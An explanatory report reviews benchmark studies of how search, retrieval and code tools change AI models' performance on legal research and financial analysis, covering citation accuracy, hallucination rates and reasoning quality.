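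The records for the trailer question show how models wasted effort. Kimi made 174 calls, 117 of them web searches, and met all 12 criteria, but its answer failed because it cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never opened the case-law database, and the answer it wrote from web pages earned 76 percent of the points. Opus made 38 calls and cited eight valid authorities but missed one criterion. The five models with full marks each made between 37 and 45 calls.

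Newer models show the same pattern. On November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77 percent. Three models tied for second at 55.29 percent, including Muse Spark 1.3 Max, which took about five minutes and $0.59 per question, and Claude Fable 5.1, which took 57 minutes and $23.06. The percentages match 116 and 115 correct answers on the 208 questions that Drozdov and colleagues set aside as a test set, so first and second place differ by one question. These scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier results, which cover all 413 questions.

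Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between answer length and the all-pass rate was about 0.7, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer and GPT-5.4-mini about 350, while the attorneys' model answers averaged 536. Drozdov and colleagues think length mostly reflects general ability. They read some of the answers and found that the extra text was largely headings, background law and elements of a rule that nobody disputed. GPT-5.5 also came second with about 990 words per answer. But the rubric doesn't penalize extra material, so a longer answer also has more chances to meet a criterion.

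The number of authorities a model cites is an even better guide to its all-pass rate, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 calculated from the published averages. The top three models cited 8.6 to 10.8 authorities per answer, and the bottom four cited 4.0 to 4.7. We would expect this pattern because the test requires about six.

Models had particular trouble when authorities conflicted. They were fully correct on 20.4 percent of the 116 questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9 percent of the rest, and every model did worse on the first group. The engineer's question would belong in that group if Texas courts would enforce her agreement and California courts would not. The 116 questions did not have longer rubrics than the others. Drozdov and colleagues estimated that the odds of a fully correct answer on these questions were 0.68 times the odds on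 the others, after adjusting for rubric length, number of sources and area of law, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.48 to 0.96.

Questions about whether a rule is still good law were no harder than average, with a pass rate of 28.7 percent. A model can often answer those by finding a later decision. When two courts disagree, it may find both decisions and still have to argue for one. But the researchers did not publish scores without tools by question type, so search may have helped just as much on questions about conflicting authorities, where scores may simply have been lower to begin with.

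### Adding one source at a time

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test of what each kind of search contributes. A single model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, wrote 72 long research reports on Chinese law, first with no tools, then with legislation search, then with case search added, and finally with web search as well. The instructions stayed the same throughout.

They scored every citation on three properties, each from 0 to 1:

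- **Existence** is whether the cited law or case can be found. One system cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that appears in no legal database.
- **Fidelity** is whether the report describes the source correctly. Another report said a court had treated a transfer of land rights between family members as a gift. The judgment is real, but one of the parties had made that argument and the court had rejected it.
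- **Applicability** is whether the source supports the claim attached to it. A report claimed that the ordinary rule for revoking gifts does not cover gifts in divorce agreements, and cited an article that states the ordinary rule and says nothing about divorce.

A report's Trust score is the average product of the three:

Trust = (1/N) Σᵢ Eᵢ Fᵢ Aᵢ

where N is the number of citations. A real statute (1) that the report describes with an important omission (0.5) and that only partly supports the claim (0.5) scores 0.25. A report without citations gets a Trust score of 1, so the measure means little by itself. Li and colleagues combine it with Coverage, which is how fully a report deals with the assigned issues, and Support, which is how much legal authority it offers, right or wrong. The Final score is (Coverage + Support) × Trust and can range from 0 to 2.

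| Tools | Support | Trust | Final | Case citations in 72 reports | Tool calls per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3153 | 0.7744 | 0.9612 | 4 | 0 |
| Law search | 0.3427 | 0.7951 | 0.9718 | 2 | 1.97 |
| Law and case search | 0.4857 | 0.7433 | 1.0329 | 146 | 4.15 |
| Law, case and web search | 0.4197 | 0.7441 | 0.9903 | 73 | 6.10 |

Law search changed little because Qwen already knew the legislation. Without any tools, it cited 837 laws across the 72 reports, with an average existence score of 0.91. It could recall hardly any cases, and case search raised the number it cited to about two per report. The added cases raised Support sharply. They also lowered Trust because Qwen made more mistakes with cases than with statutes.

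Adding web search then halved the number of case citations, from 146 to 73. Web searches made up 1.94 of Qwen's 6.10 calls, which leaves about 4.16 for laws and cases, almost exactly as many as before. Qwen apparently searched the legal databases about as often but made less use of the cases in its reports. Web articles that summarize the law may have taken their place, although Li and colleagues did not test this. The remaining case citations were also less likely to be real. The existence scores imply that about 117 of the 146 cases could be found before web search, and about 48 of the 73 afterwards.

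The effect on overall quality is less certain. When Li and colleagues resampled the 72 reports to see how much the averages might vary, the average Final score ranged from 0.979 to 1.088 with law and case search and from 0.924 to 1.053 with web search added, so the ranges overlap considerably. The experiment also covers only one model and one legal system, and case law carries a different weight in American courts.

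Li and colleagues then had a language model use the results of the citation checks to revise the reports that Qwen had written with law and case search. When the feedback identified only nonexistent citations, Trust rose from 0.7433 to 0.8134. When it also identified misdescribed or misapplied sources, Trust reached 0.8883, and the Final score rose from 1.0329 to 1.1708.

Much of this improvement came from deletion. The full revision cut case citations from 146 to 74 and reduced Support from 0.4857 to 0.4223. Web search had left almost the same number of cases, but the revised reports scored far higher, so it mattered which cases were kept. The revision had a built-in advantage because the checks that guided it also produced the final scores. Those checks are reasonably accurate, because a legal expert who audited a sample gave the same scores 94 percent of the time.

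### Commercial legal tools and the people who use them

Law firms mostly buy finished products, which combine a language model with a company's own legal database. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of these products' errors, ran 202 legal queries between March and May 2024. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one query in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65 percent of queries, Westlaw on about 42 percent and Practical Law on about 19 percent.

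All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search, partly because they answered fewer queries. Practical Law, which draws only on articles by its in-house lawyers, gave refusals or other incomplete answers to 62 percent of the queries. When Westlaw and Practical Law answered, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

Many of the errors involved real documents that the products misread. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when in fact a defendant had argued this and lost. Qwen's research system made the same mistake two years later with the Chinese gift case. Judges set out the losing side's arguments before rejecting them, so an excerpt from the middle of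 an opinion may not make clear whether a statement is the court's view or a party's argument.

Magesh and colleagues add that retrieval is hard in law because search systems generally look for similar wording, while whether a case applies depends on which court decided it, when, and on what facts. A search can therefore return a ruling that matches the wording of the question but comes from the wrong state.

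Retrieval and reasoning seem to help with different parts of legal work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 127 law students worked on six assignments with no AI, with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, or with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. On four of the assignments, o1-preview improved quality by about 10 to 28 percent and Vincent AI by 8 to 15 percent. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) described the working paper's results.

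The reasoning model, o1-preview, also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. However, students who used it handed in work with 11 hallucinations in total, compared with 3 for students who used Vincent AI. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The only clear gain in accuracy came from o1-preview, on an assignment about a single document that the students already had.

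The trial compared two products built on different models, so it does not show how retrieval would have affected o1-preview's performance. Schwarcz and colleagues expected retrieval and reasoning together to work better than either alone, and the models in Legal Research Bench now have both. The vendors supplied their products free, while two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study.

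Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues posted results from a second trial, with about 100 students, in April 2026. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only for final editing. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported that AI improved performance by nearly 60 percent and that early use did not weaken the students' later understanding of the law. The trial tested AI assistance as a whole, not search.

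A legal database may matter less than vendors suggest. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a report from October 2025, compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the open web. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions from law firms without knowing the source of each answer. The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80 percent for accuracy, but the legal products scored six points higher for citation quality. ChatGPT's citations were better only on questions that depended on the latest material. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or a law, it sometimes disclosed this and answered from its training data, which earned partial credit.

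Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 percent overall, while the four products scored 74 to 78 percent. Scores were again lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. They were 14 points lower on average across the 14 such questions, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

Vals AI did not test any product with search off, so its report compares a private database with the open web but does not measure how well the products work from memory. The sample is also selective. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken part and then kept its results private. Vendors with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published averages may overstate how well legal products perform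 in general.

These studies describe products that are now one or two generations old. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) counts Microsoft, which launched its product in October 2026, as the fourth AI giant in five months to build out a legal line. The testing company Artificial Analysis tested one newcomer, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, on tasks such as reviewing a folder of acquisition contracts. It found 0.03 material hallucinations per task. That is far below the 2024 rates, but the contracts came with the task, so Astra did not have to find its own sources as Lexis and Westlaw did. Astra met 94.4 percent of the criteria and produced a fully correct report, free of material hallucinations, on 20.8 percent of the tasks.

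## When do search and calculation tools improve financial work?

Tools improve financial answers most when a model lacks a fact that a document or data series contains, such as a newly amended accounting rule or a month of share prices. On 321 questions from Japanese professional exams, all twelve models in a recent test scored higher with a terminal and web access, and one gained 30 points out of 100. Retrieval helped much less with questions about the accounts of large American companies, which the stronger models could already discuss from memory. A model with tools must still decide which figures matter and what follows from them. Much of the credit on PRBench's finance questions seems to depend on these decisions, and search slightly lowered the average score on those questions.

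### Exams on current Japanese rules

Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) built *JFinBench* from the 2026 editions of six exams for Japanese accountants, tax advisers, financial planners, bank staff and bookkeepers. They chose new exams because models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. Tax and accounting rules change often, so each prompt gave the date of the law to apply, such as April 1, 2026. About 60 percent of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require amounts, completed forms or essays.

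Each model had to answer in a single response without tools, but with tools it had up to six hours per question and a terminal from which it could fetch web pages and run programs. The researchers ran each model three times in each condition. They tried two general-purpose harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, plus the model maker's own harness where possible, and reported the best result.

| Model | No tools | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Maker's harness | Gain, best harness | Gain, Terminus-2 |
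|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 | +9.5 | +8.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 | +11.1 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | – | +18.4 | +15.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 81.8 | +23.4 | +20.8 |
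| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 81.6 | +24.2 | +23.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 | +15.6 | +11.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 75.1 | +16.9 | +11.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 | – | +29.9 | +29.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 75.8 | +24.9 | +22.3 |

The published gains average 15.3 points, but they are somewhat inflated because they use the best score from two or three harnesses, which is usually a little high by chance. With the Terminus-2 harness alone, every model still gained, by 13.3 points on average. Choosing the best harness therefore added about two points on average, though about five for Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4.

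Two models scored lower with tools than without them when run in their makers' own harnesses. Claude Fable 5 fell from 95.8 to 91.9 in Claude Code. Kimi K2.6 fell from 59.1 to 43.9 in Kimi Code, although it scored 74.7 in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers do not explain these drops. The harness might give unhelpful instructions, display pages badly or fail to collect a finished answer, none of which would be over-reliance on sources. Akyürek and colleagues published only one search score per model, so an unsuitable harness could also explain some of the losses on PRBench.

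### Missing rules and rare arithmetic errors

Sugiura and colleagues had a language model classify the failed answers from one run without tools. Missing or misremembered knowledge was the most common cause overall, and pure arithmetic errors were rare. Models often described the purpose of a legal provision correctly but failed to list its requirements. One of the researchers classified 30 failures by hand and agreed with the language model on 26.

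More reasoning did little to fill such gaps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 2.6 times as much text at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, but scored only 1.4 points higher. Tools raised its score by 15.5 points in Terminus-2.

The four models whose tool use was examined retrieved web material in 56 to 66 percent of tasks and ran calculations in 9 to 28 percent. All four most often consulted e-Gov, the Japanese government's statute database. GLM 5.3 Flash also used the search engine DuckDuckGo in 47 percent of tasks, while the two proprietary models used it in at most 11 percent.

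One accounting question requires picking the two correct statements out of four about corporate reporting. A March 2026 amendment had merged two sets of rules and renumbered the articles. Claude Fable 5, whose reported training data ends in January 2026, failed the question in all three runs without tools. Twice it chose the wrong pair, citing articles by their old numbers, and once it gave no answer. With tools, it requested the statutes as they stood on April 1. It searched the old rules for a term in the question, found nothing, then tried the merged rules and found the article that settled the point. It answered correctly in all three runs, one of which took 39 minutes.

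The largest gains may come only partly from looking things up. Without tools, five models sometimes reasoned until they reached their output limit and never gave an answer. Four of them (GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash and the two MiMo models) had the four largest gains. Working in shorter steps might have prevented some of these failures even without the web.

The highest-scoring models had little room to improve. Claude Fable 5 started only 4.2 points short of a perfect score, and about four-fifths of that shortfall came from the tax accountant exam, which consists of essays and long calculations. Its 0.6-point gain is close to the normal variation between its runs. GPT-6 Astra started lower but ended higher, so limited room for improvement does not fully explain Claude's small gain.

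The models ranked in a similar order with and without tools (rank correlation 0.87). Sugiura and colleagues suggest that a model's own knowledge helps it decide what to look up and how to use what it finds. That is plausible, but a more capable model would probably do better both with and without tools regardless.

### Share prices and company accounts

Investment questions often require a judgment based on several figures, unlike exam questions about a rule, whose answers are usually in a statute. In *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieval helps with investment questions. They wrote 1,400 questions about companies in the NASDAQ-100, an index of large US-listed companies, and used 400 that a financial expert had checked.

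Of these 400 questions, 143 are about company fundamentals, which are figures from a company's accounts, such as its profit relative to its assets. Another 122 are about trading signals, which are patterns in share prices and trading volume. The remaining 135 are hybrid questions that require both.

One trading question was whether NVIDIA's "pullback" in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. The share price had not pulled back that month, but three of four leading models accepted the premise and recommended buying. A model can't detect that error by reasoning alone, but it could by checking daily prices.

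Six models answered the 400 questions with and without retrieved material. A RAG system, rather than the models' own searches, supplied regulatory filings for questions about fundamentals, daily prices and volumes for trading questions, and both for hybrid questions. An LLM judge scored each answer's accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity from 1 to 5, checking both versions against the same evidence. The table shows the average score without retrieval and the change with it.

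| Model | Fundamentals | Change | Trading | Change | Hybrid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.20 | −0.14 | 2.06 | +0.35 | 3.08 | +0.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.19 | −0.10 | 2.11 | +0.33 | 3.09 | +0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.10 | −0.06 | 2.04 | +0.46 | 3.00 | +0.32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.88 | −0.03 | 1.91 | +0.23 | 2.81 | +0.48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.65 | +0.06 | 1.93 | +0.41 | 2.68 | +0.25 |
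| Ministral 3 8B | 2.45 | +0.14 | 1.92 | +0.32 | 2.38 | +0.31 |

Retrieval raised every model's trading and hybrid scores, and all twelve gains were statistically significant. The trading answers were still poor, and the best average with retrieval was 2.50 out of 5.

On fundamentals, only Ministral's gain was statistically significant, and the four losses could be due to chance. Still, the better a model did without retrieval, the less retrieval helped it. Luck in the scores without retrieval could produce some of this pattern, but we would also expect it if the filings mostly repeated what the stronger models already knew.

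The comparison also favored the models when they worked without retrieval, because each wrote four candidate answers and chose its best, but wrote only two with retrieval. The trading and hybrid gains may therefore be underestimates, and the filings may not have caused the small losses on fundamentals.

In at least one case, though, retrieving filings made an answer worse. The question was whether Apple or Netflix generated more cash per dollar of assets in the third quarter of 2025. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4-mini correctly chose Apple and scored 4.5, although it gave no figures for the quarter. With retrieval, it divided Apple's 2025 cash flow by its 2023 assets, did not identify which company was ahead, and scored 2.5. When the model instead received the calculated ratios, 8.4 cents for Apple and 4.6 cents for Netflix, it gave a perfect answer.

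### Choosing evidence and reasoning from it

Agrawal and colleagues then tried to separate models' ability to choose evidence from their ability to reason from it. Seven models, including three from the first experiment, answered the questions under different conditions. In one, they received a full set of ready-made indicators, such as profit ratios and price momentum, with passages from filings where relevant. In another, they received only the indicators an expert had marked as relevant, called oracle evidence. The models never saw the reference answer.

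Oracle evidence raised every model's overall score by 0.17 to 0.65 points, so the models had lost points by failing to pick out the right figures from a larger set. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 4.69 to 4.88 out of 5. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 2.91 to 3.47 but was still 1.53 points short of full marks.

For six of the seven models, the gain from oracle evidence was smaller than the shortfall that remained. The gain was larger only for GPT-5.4-mini. The other six apparently lost more points interpreting the right figures and writing the answer than choosing the figures. These comparisons are approximate because the judge checked each answer against the evidence supplied in that condition, so the standard was not identical across conditions.

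The researchers conclude that identifying the relevant signals is the main difficulty on fundamentals questions, but their results support that conclusion better for trading questions. Oracle evidence raised trading scores by 0.33 to 0.91 points and fundamentals scores by 0.01 to 0.47, and every model gained more on trading. Some models had little room to improve on fundamentals because their scores were already high.

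### What calculation tools add

Agrawal and colleagues also tested a setup in which the models received raw market data and the system could request particular indicators from a fixed menu of calculations. On trading questions, four models did significantly better with this setup than with the full set of ready-made indicators, by 0.29 to 0.64 points. This may be because the requested indicators were fewer and more relevant.

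On fundamentals, six of the seven models did worse in the tool condition, by as much as 1.03 points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that selective use of tools can remove context that a model needs. A simpler explanation is that, by their description, the tool condition for fundamentals supplied only filings, without the ready-made ratios or calculations on request. The drop therefore shows how useful finished ratios are, but it is little evidence about whether calculation tools do harm. On the Apple and Netflix question, for example, the filings in the tool condition lacked the Netflix data, and GPT-5.4-mini declined to choose.

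More elaborate calculations did not always improve answers. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4-mini forecasts from TimesFM 2.5, a model that predicts how a series of numbers will continue. On trading questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 3.70 with the forecasts and 4.44 with the ordinary indicators. One question was which price moves had the strongest support from trading volume. The forecasts contained no volume data, so GPT-5.4-mini used the uncertainty of the price forecast instead and scored 2.5.

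*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 123 financial research tasks that required them to find figures and then calculate with them. Every model had web search, a page reader and a code interpreter. The study didn't test models without tools, so it can't show how much the tools helped, but it does show where models with tools lose points.

Every model scored higher on finding raw information than on calculating and forming an answer. The gap averaged about 13 percentage points, ranging from 5.27 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 21.80 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Wang and colleagues call calculation and answer formation a consistent bottleneck.

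The scoring makes that bottleneck look worse than it is. One task is to calculate Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all U.S. social media advertising. The model has to find four quarterly figures, add them to get $85.278 billion, and divide by $117.70 billion from an industry report to get 72.45 percent. The rubric gives 20 points for identifying the two sources, 50 for extracting the figures, and 30 for the calculation and answer.

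Suppose a model finds and adds the four Meta figures correctly but cannot find the industry total. It earns 30 of the 50 points for extracting figures, or 60 percent. It earns 10 of the 30 calculation points, or 33 percent, because it cannot do the division or report the result. Its calculation score is 27 percentage points lower even though it made no arithmetic errors. Part of the gap in the published scores must come from figures that models failed to find, although the researchers did not measure how much.

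In the Meta task, even correct arithmetic somewhat overstates Meta's share of the U.S. market, because Meta's figure includes Canada and the industry total does not. A careful analyst would mention this, but the rubric gives no credit for it.

A correct answer may also be hard for a reader to check. Of the 1,150 correct answers that Wang and colleagues could analyze for this, 201 left out some of the evidence the rubric required. The share was 9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judge saw only the final answers, so some models may have found the evidence but not reported it.

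None of these three tests compares the same model with and without a code interpreter while leaving search unchanged. PRBench makes this comparison, and the interpreter made almost no difference to its finance scores. That result fits JFinBench, where few failures came from arithmetic alone. Code may help more on tasks with long series of numbers, but these experiments do not measure that benefit separately.

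### Web access and the right documents

Web access helps little if a model can't find the right document or read its tables. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), researchers at the data company Databricks tested models on 133 questions about U.S. Treasury Bulletins, a series that goes back to 1939 and fills 89,000 pages. Leading models answered fewer than 5 percent correctly from memory and fewer than 12 percent with web access. When the researchers gave models the whole collection, average accuracy rose to 34.1 percent.

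Models score low when working from memory or the web partly because Databricks, when it created the original set of questions, tried to remove any that models could answer in those ways. The results therefore show that models can't answer some questions without the right documents, but not how often web search fails on ordinary financial questions.

Even with the documents, the models got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. They had to find the right table among thousands and deal with old scans, changing units and figures that the Treasury later revised. Converting the pages into a more structured form raised accuracy by an average of 16.1 percent in relative terms, or roughly five percentage points from that starting level. People also found the search hard, taking an average of 50 minutes per question on a sample of the original questions, mostly to locate the information.

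Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* reports similar results on 90 new questions about federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Five models averaged 26.0 percent in their makers' harnesses and gained 24 points in Databricks' own product, Genie, which converts the documents in advance. A partly different group of four leading models gained 15.3 points. Databricks sells Genie, so it has an interest in these results, but converting the documents in advance plausibly explains the improvement. In its maker's harness, Claude Fable 5 repeatedly tried to extract text from the same kinds of documents, at an average cost of $37.36 per attempt. In Genie, it scored 14.4 points higher at about a ninth of the cost.

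One of the new questions shows how much a calculation depends on its inputs. The model has to find Medicare spending for each year from 1990 to 1994, fit a straight line and report the average annual increase. If y₁ to y₅ are the five annual figures, the slope of the line is

b = (2y₅ + y₄ − y₂ − 2y₁) ÷ 10

A code interpreter will calculate this correctly every time, but the Treasury revises its figures, and the question requires the latest version of each. If a revision raised the 1990 figure by $1 billion and the model used the old one, its estimate would be $200 million a year too high. The model would get no credit, because the test requires an exact match.

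### Which questions benefit from tools

If tools mainly supply missing facts, the models that lack the most facts should gain the most. This was broadly true on the Japanese exams and the questions about company fundamentals, but not on PRBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest finance score without search and its score fell the most with search. Either missing facts were not Gemini's main problem, or its searches did not find the ones it needed.

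Facts may also have been a small part of the task, as in the PRBench question about bank liquidity, where most of the credit is for designing a plan. By contrast, once a model finds the amended article for the Japanese accounting question, it only has to compare the article with the statements.

Trading and hybrid questions fall between these extremes. A model needs prices to answer them, but it also has to choose the relevant signals and interpret them. Retrieval helped on these questions, and giving the model preselected evidence helped further.

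Whether search helps a bank treasurer could therefore depend on her question. If she wants to know whether a regulator has changed the formula for the liquidity coverage ratio, search should help, because an official document will contain the answer. If she wants to know which of her bank's assets to sell first in a crisis, a web search will mostly find general advice and other banks' plans. The model would do better with her bank's figures, but it would still have to weigh the cost of each sale.

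## How can retrieved material crowd out a cohesive argument?

Search results can weaken an argument if a model summarizes its sources one by one, reports a rule without applying it, reasons less well because its prompt is longer, or stops reasoning once it finds something plausible. Experiments have found most of these effects, though mainly in mathematics and exam questions. When search lowered scores on PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues blamed a problem of this kind, but weak search results, software settings and chance could also explain much of what they found.

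### Why the rubrics do not measure cohesion

Akyürek and colleagues complained that models with search failed to give a cohesive answer, but they don't explain how they judged cohesion, and their rubrics don't measure it directly. Each criterion covers one aspect of an answer, and the judge decides on each criterion separately. The researchers sorted the legal criteria into eight categories, none of which covers whether the parts of an answer fit together. For example, Legal Accuracy covers whether an answer states the right law, and Application of Law to the Facts covers what that law means for the client.

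Suppose the California engineer asks whether she can take the job in Los Angeles, and a model answers with a list of what it found:

> A law firm's guide explains that California voids most non-compete agreements. Another article notes an exception for people who sell a business. A news story describes a California statute that made employers notify workers whose non-competes were void. A Texas firm writes that Texas courts enforce reasonable agreements. The law is complicated, so you may want to speak to an attorney.

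An answer that argues from the rule to her facts and then to a conclusion might look like this:

> California voids most non-compete agreements, but an owner who sells her whole stake in a business can promise the buyer not to compete where that business operated. You sold your whole stake and made the promise as part of the sale, so the exception probably covers you. You could argue that selling 3 percent doesn't count as selling a business, but that argument is weak if the buyer paid a real price. California law probably governs because you live and would work there. Texas courts also enforce reasonable promises of this kind, so the choice of law is unlikely to change the result. I would ask the buyer for a waiver before accepting.

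The invented rubric from earlier grades them as follows.

| Criterion | Points | List of sources | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the sale-of-business exception | +10 | Met | Met |
| Applies the exception to a 3 percent owner | +8 | Missed | Met |
| Decides whether Texas law governs | +6 | Missed | Met |
| Suggests asking the buyer for a waiver | +4 | Missed | Met |
| Discusses an irrelevant statute | −5 | Penalized | Avoided |

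The list scores (10 − 5)/28, or 0.18, and the argument scores 1.00. Rearranging the argument's sentences under the names of five websites would make it much harder to follow, but it would still meet every criterion and score 1.00. If poor cohesion lowered PRBench scores, it probably did so because models left points out or added irrelevant material, not because their answers were badly organized.

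The simplest version of the claim is that models arrange their answers around their sources instead of around the client's problem. We could test this by giving a model the same pages in a different order and checking whether the order of its answer changes too. Akyürek and colleagues report no such test. Even if they are right about the structure, something else has to explain the lost points.

### Finding an answer instead of deriving it

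One possible explanation is that models report what they find but don't apply it. If so, a model with search should score as well as one without it on stating the law, but worse on applying the law to the client.

The closest controlled evidence comes from mathematics. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) found that models given a code interpreter often replaced proofs with numerical searches, and called this tool-induced myopia. The formula n² + n + 41 is a classic example of why this is a mistake. It gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a program that checked those forty cases would find no exceptions, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

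The researchers' dataset, PYMATH, has 1,679 competition problems from four existing collections. A language model selected problems that Python code would help with but could not fully solve by itself. The researchers used 1,000 for testing and the rest to develop a remedy, then ran seven models with and without their makers' code interpreters.

To study reasoning separately from accuracy, the researchers examined solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions, in random order, and picked the one with fewer errors. The researchers also measured the share of a reference solution's steps that the model left out. The figures below are percentages.

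| Model | Correct, no code | Correct, with code | Steps missing, no code | Steps missing, with code | Comparisons won by no-code solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
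| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 52.4 |

The code interpreter raised accuracy for six of the seven models, while all seven left out more steps. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues overstate this result when they write that reasoning consistently deteriorated. GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with the code interpreter for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most. The average increase in missing steps was only 2.6 percentage points, and some of it could be because the code interpreter helped models solve harder problems, which may have more steps to leave out.

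With code, models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors and unsupported assumptions. The gap in reasoning quality generally grew with the number of tool calls, though this may be because harder problems need more calls. The researchers read ten high-risk solutions per model, chosen because their measures had flagged them, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3 percent. The rate among ordinary solutions is probably much lower.

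They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a prompt instruction to treat code results "only as helpful hints" and derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 chose the resulting solutions over the model's ordinary solutions with code 52.7 percent of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. The second was further training on pairs of solutions that reached the same results, one by reasoning and the other by relying on code output. GPT-5 chose the retrained model's solutions 58.2 percent of the time, and accuracy was 27.6 percent, close to the original 27.0 percent.

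A separate model that checks solutions step by step scored both remedies below ordinary GPT-4.1 with code, which got 85.9 percent. The prompted version got 82.9 and the retrained version 83.3. The remedies seem to have produced more complete arguments without making the individual steps more reliable.

The same thing could plausibly happen with search. A model might find the sale-of-business exception and treat it as the answer without checking whether it covers someone with 3 percent. But Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested only code, and on PRBench a code interpreter hardly changed the scores. Results from legal and financial tests are consistent with the idea but don't confirm it. Models with search did worse than usual when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities, and on FinFIRST they scored lower on calculating and forming answers than on finding information. Those tasks may be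 harder with or without search.

### Longer prompts can weaken reasoning

Even accurate and useful search results make a prompt longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length hurts a model's performance when it can still find everything it needs. They put the facts of a problem at the start of a prompt, filler in the middle and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word.

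With prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2 percent lower than with short prompts. Researchers then blocked the model from reading the added filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question changed. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems still fell from 86.1 to 66.5 percent.

Scores fell less for larger commercial models of the time. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the math problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2. Claude's results are hard to interpret because the published table has identical figures for two different tasks. All these models are now old, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current ones.

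Du and colleagues propose a fix in which the model copies out the relevant facts, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt containing only those facts. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5 to 66.7 percent on the math problems. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a different test. To advise the engineer, a model could do its research, write half a page of notes on the statute and the leading cases, and draft its advice from the notes and her question. If long prompts caused the losses on PRBench, this method should recover some of the lost points.

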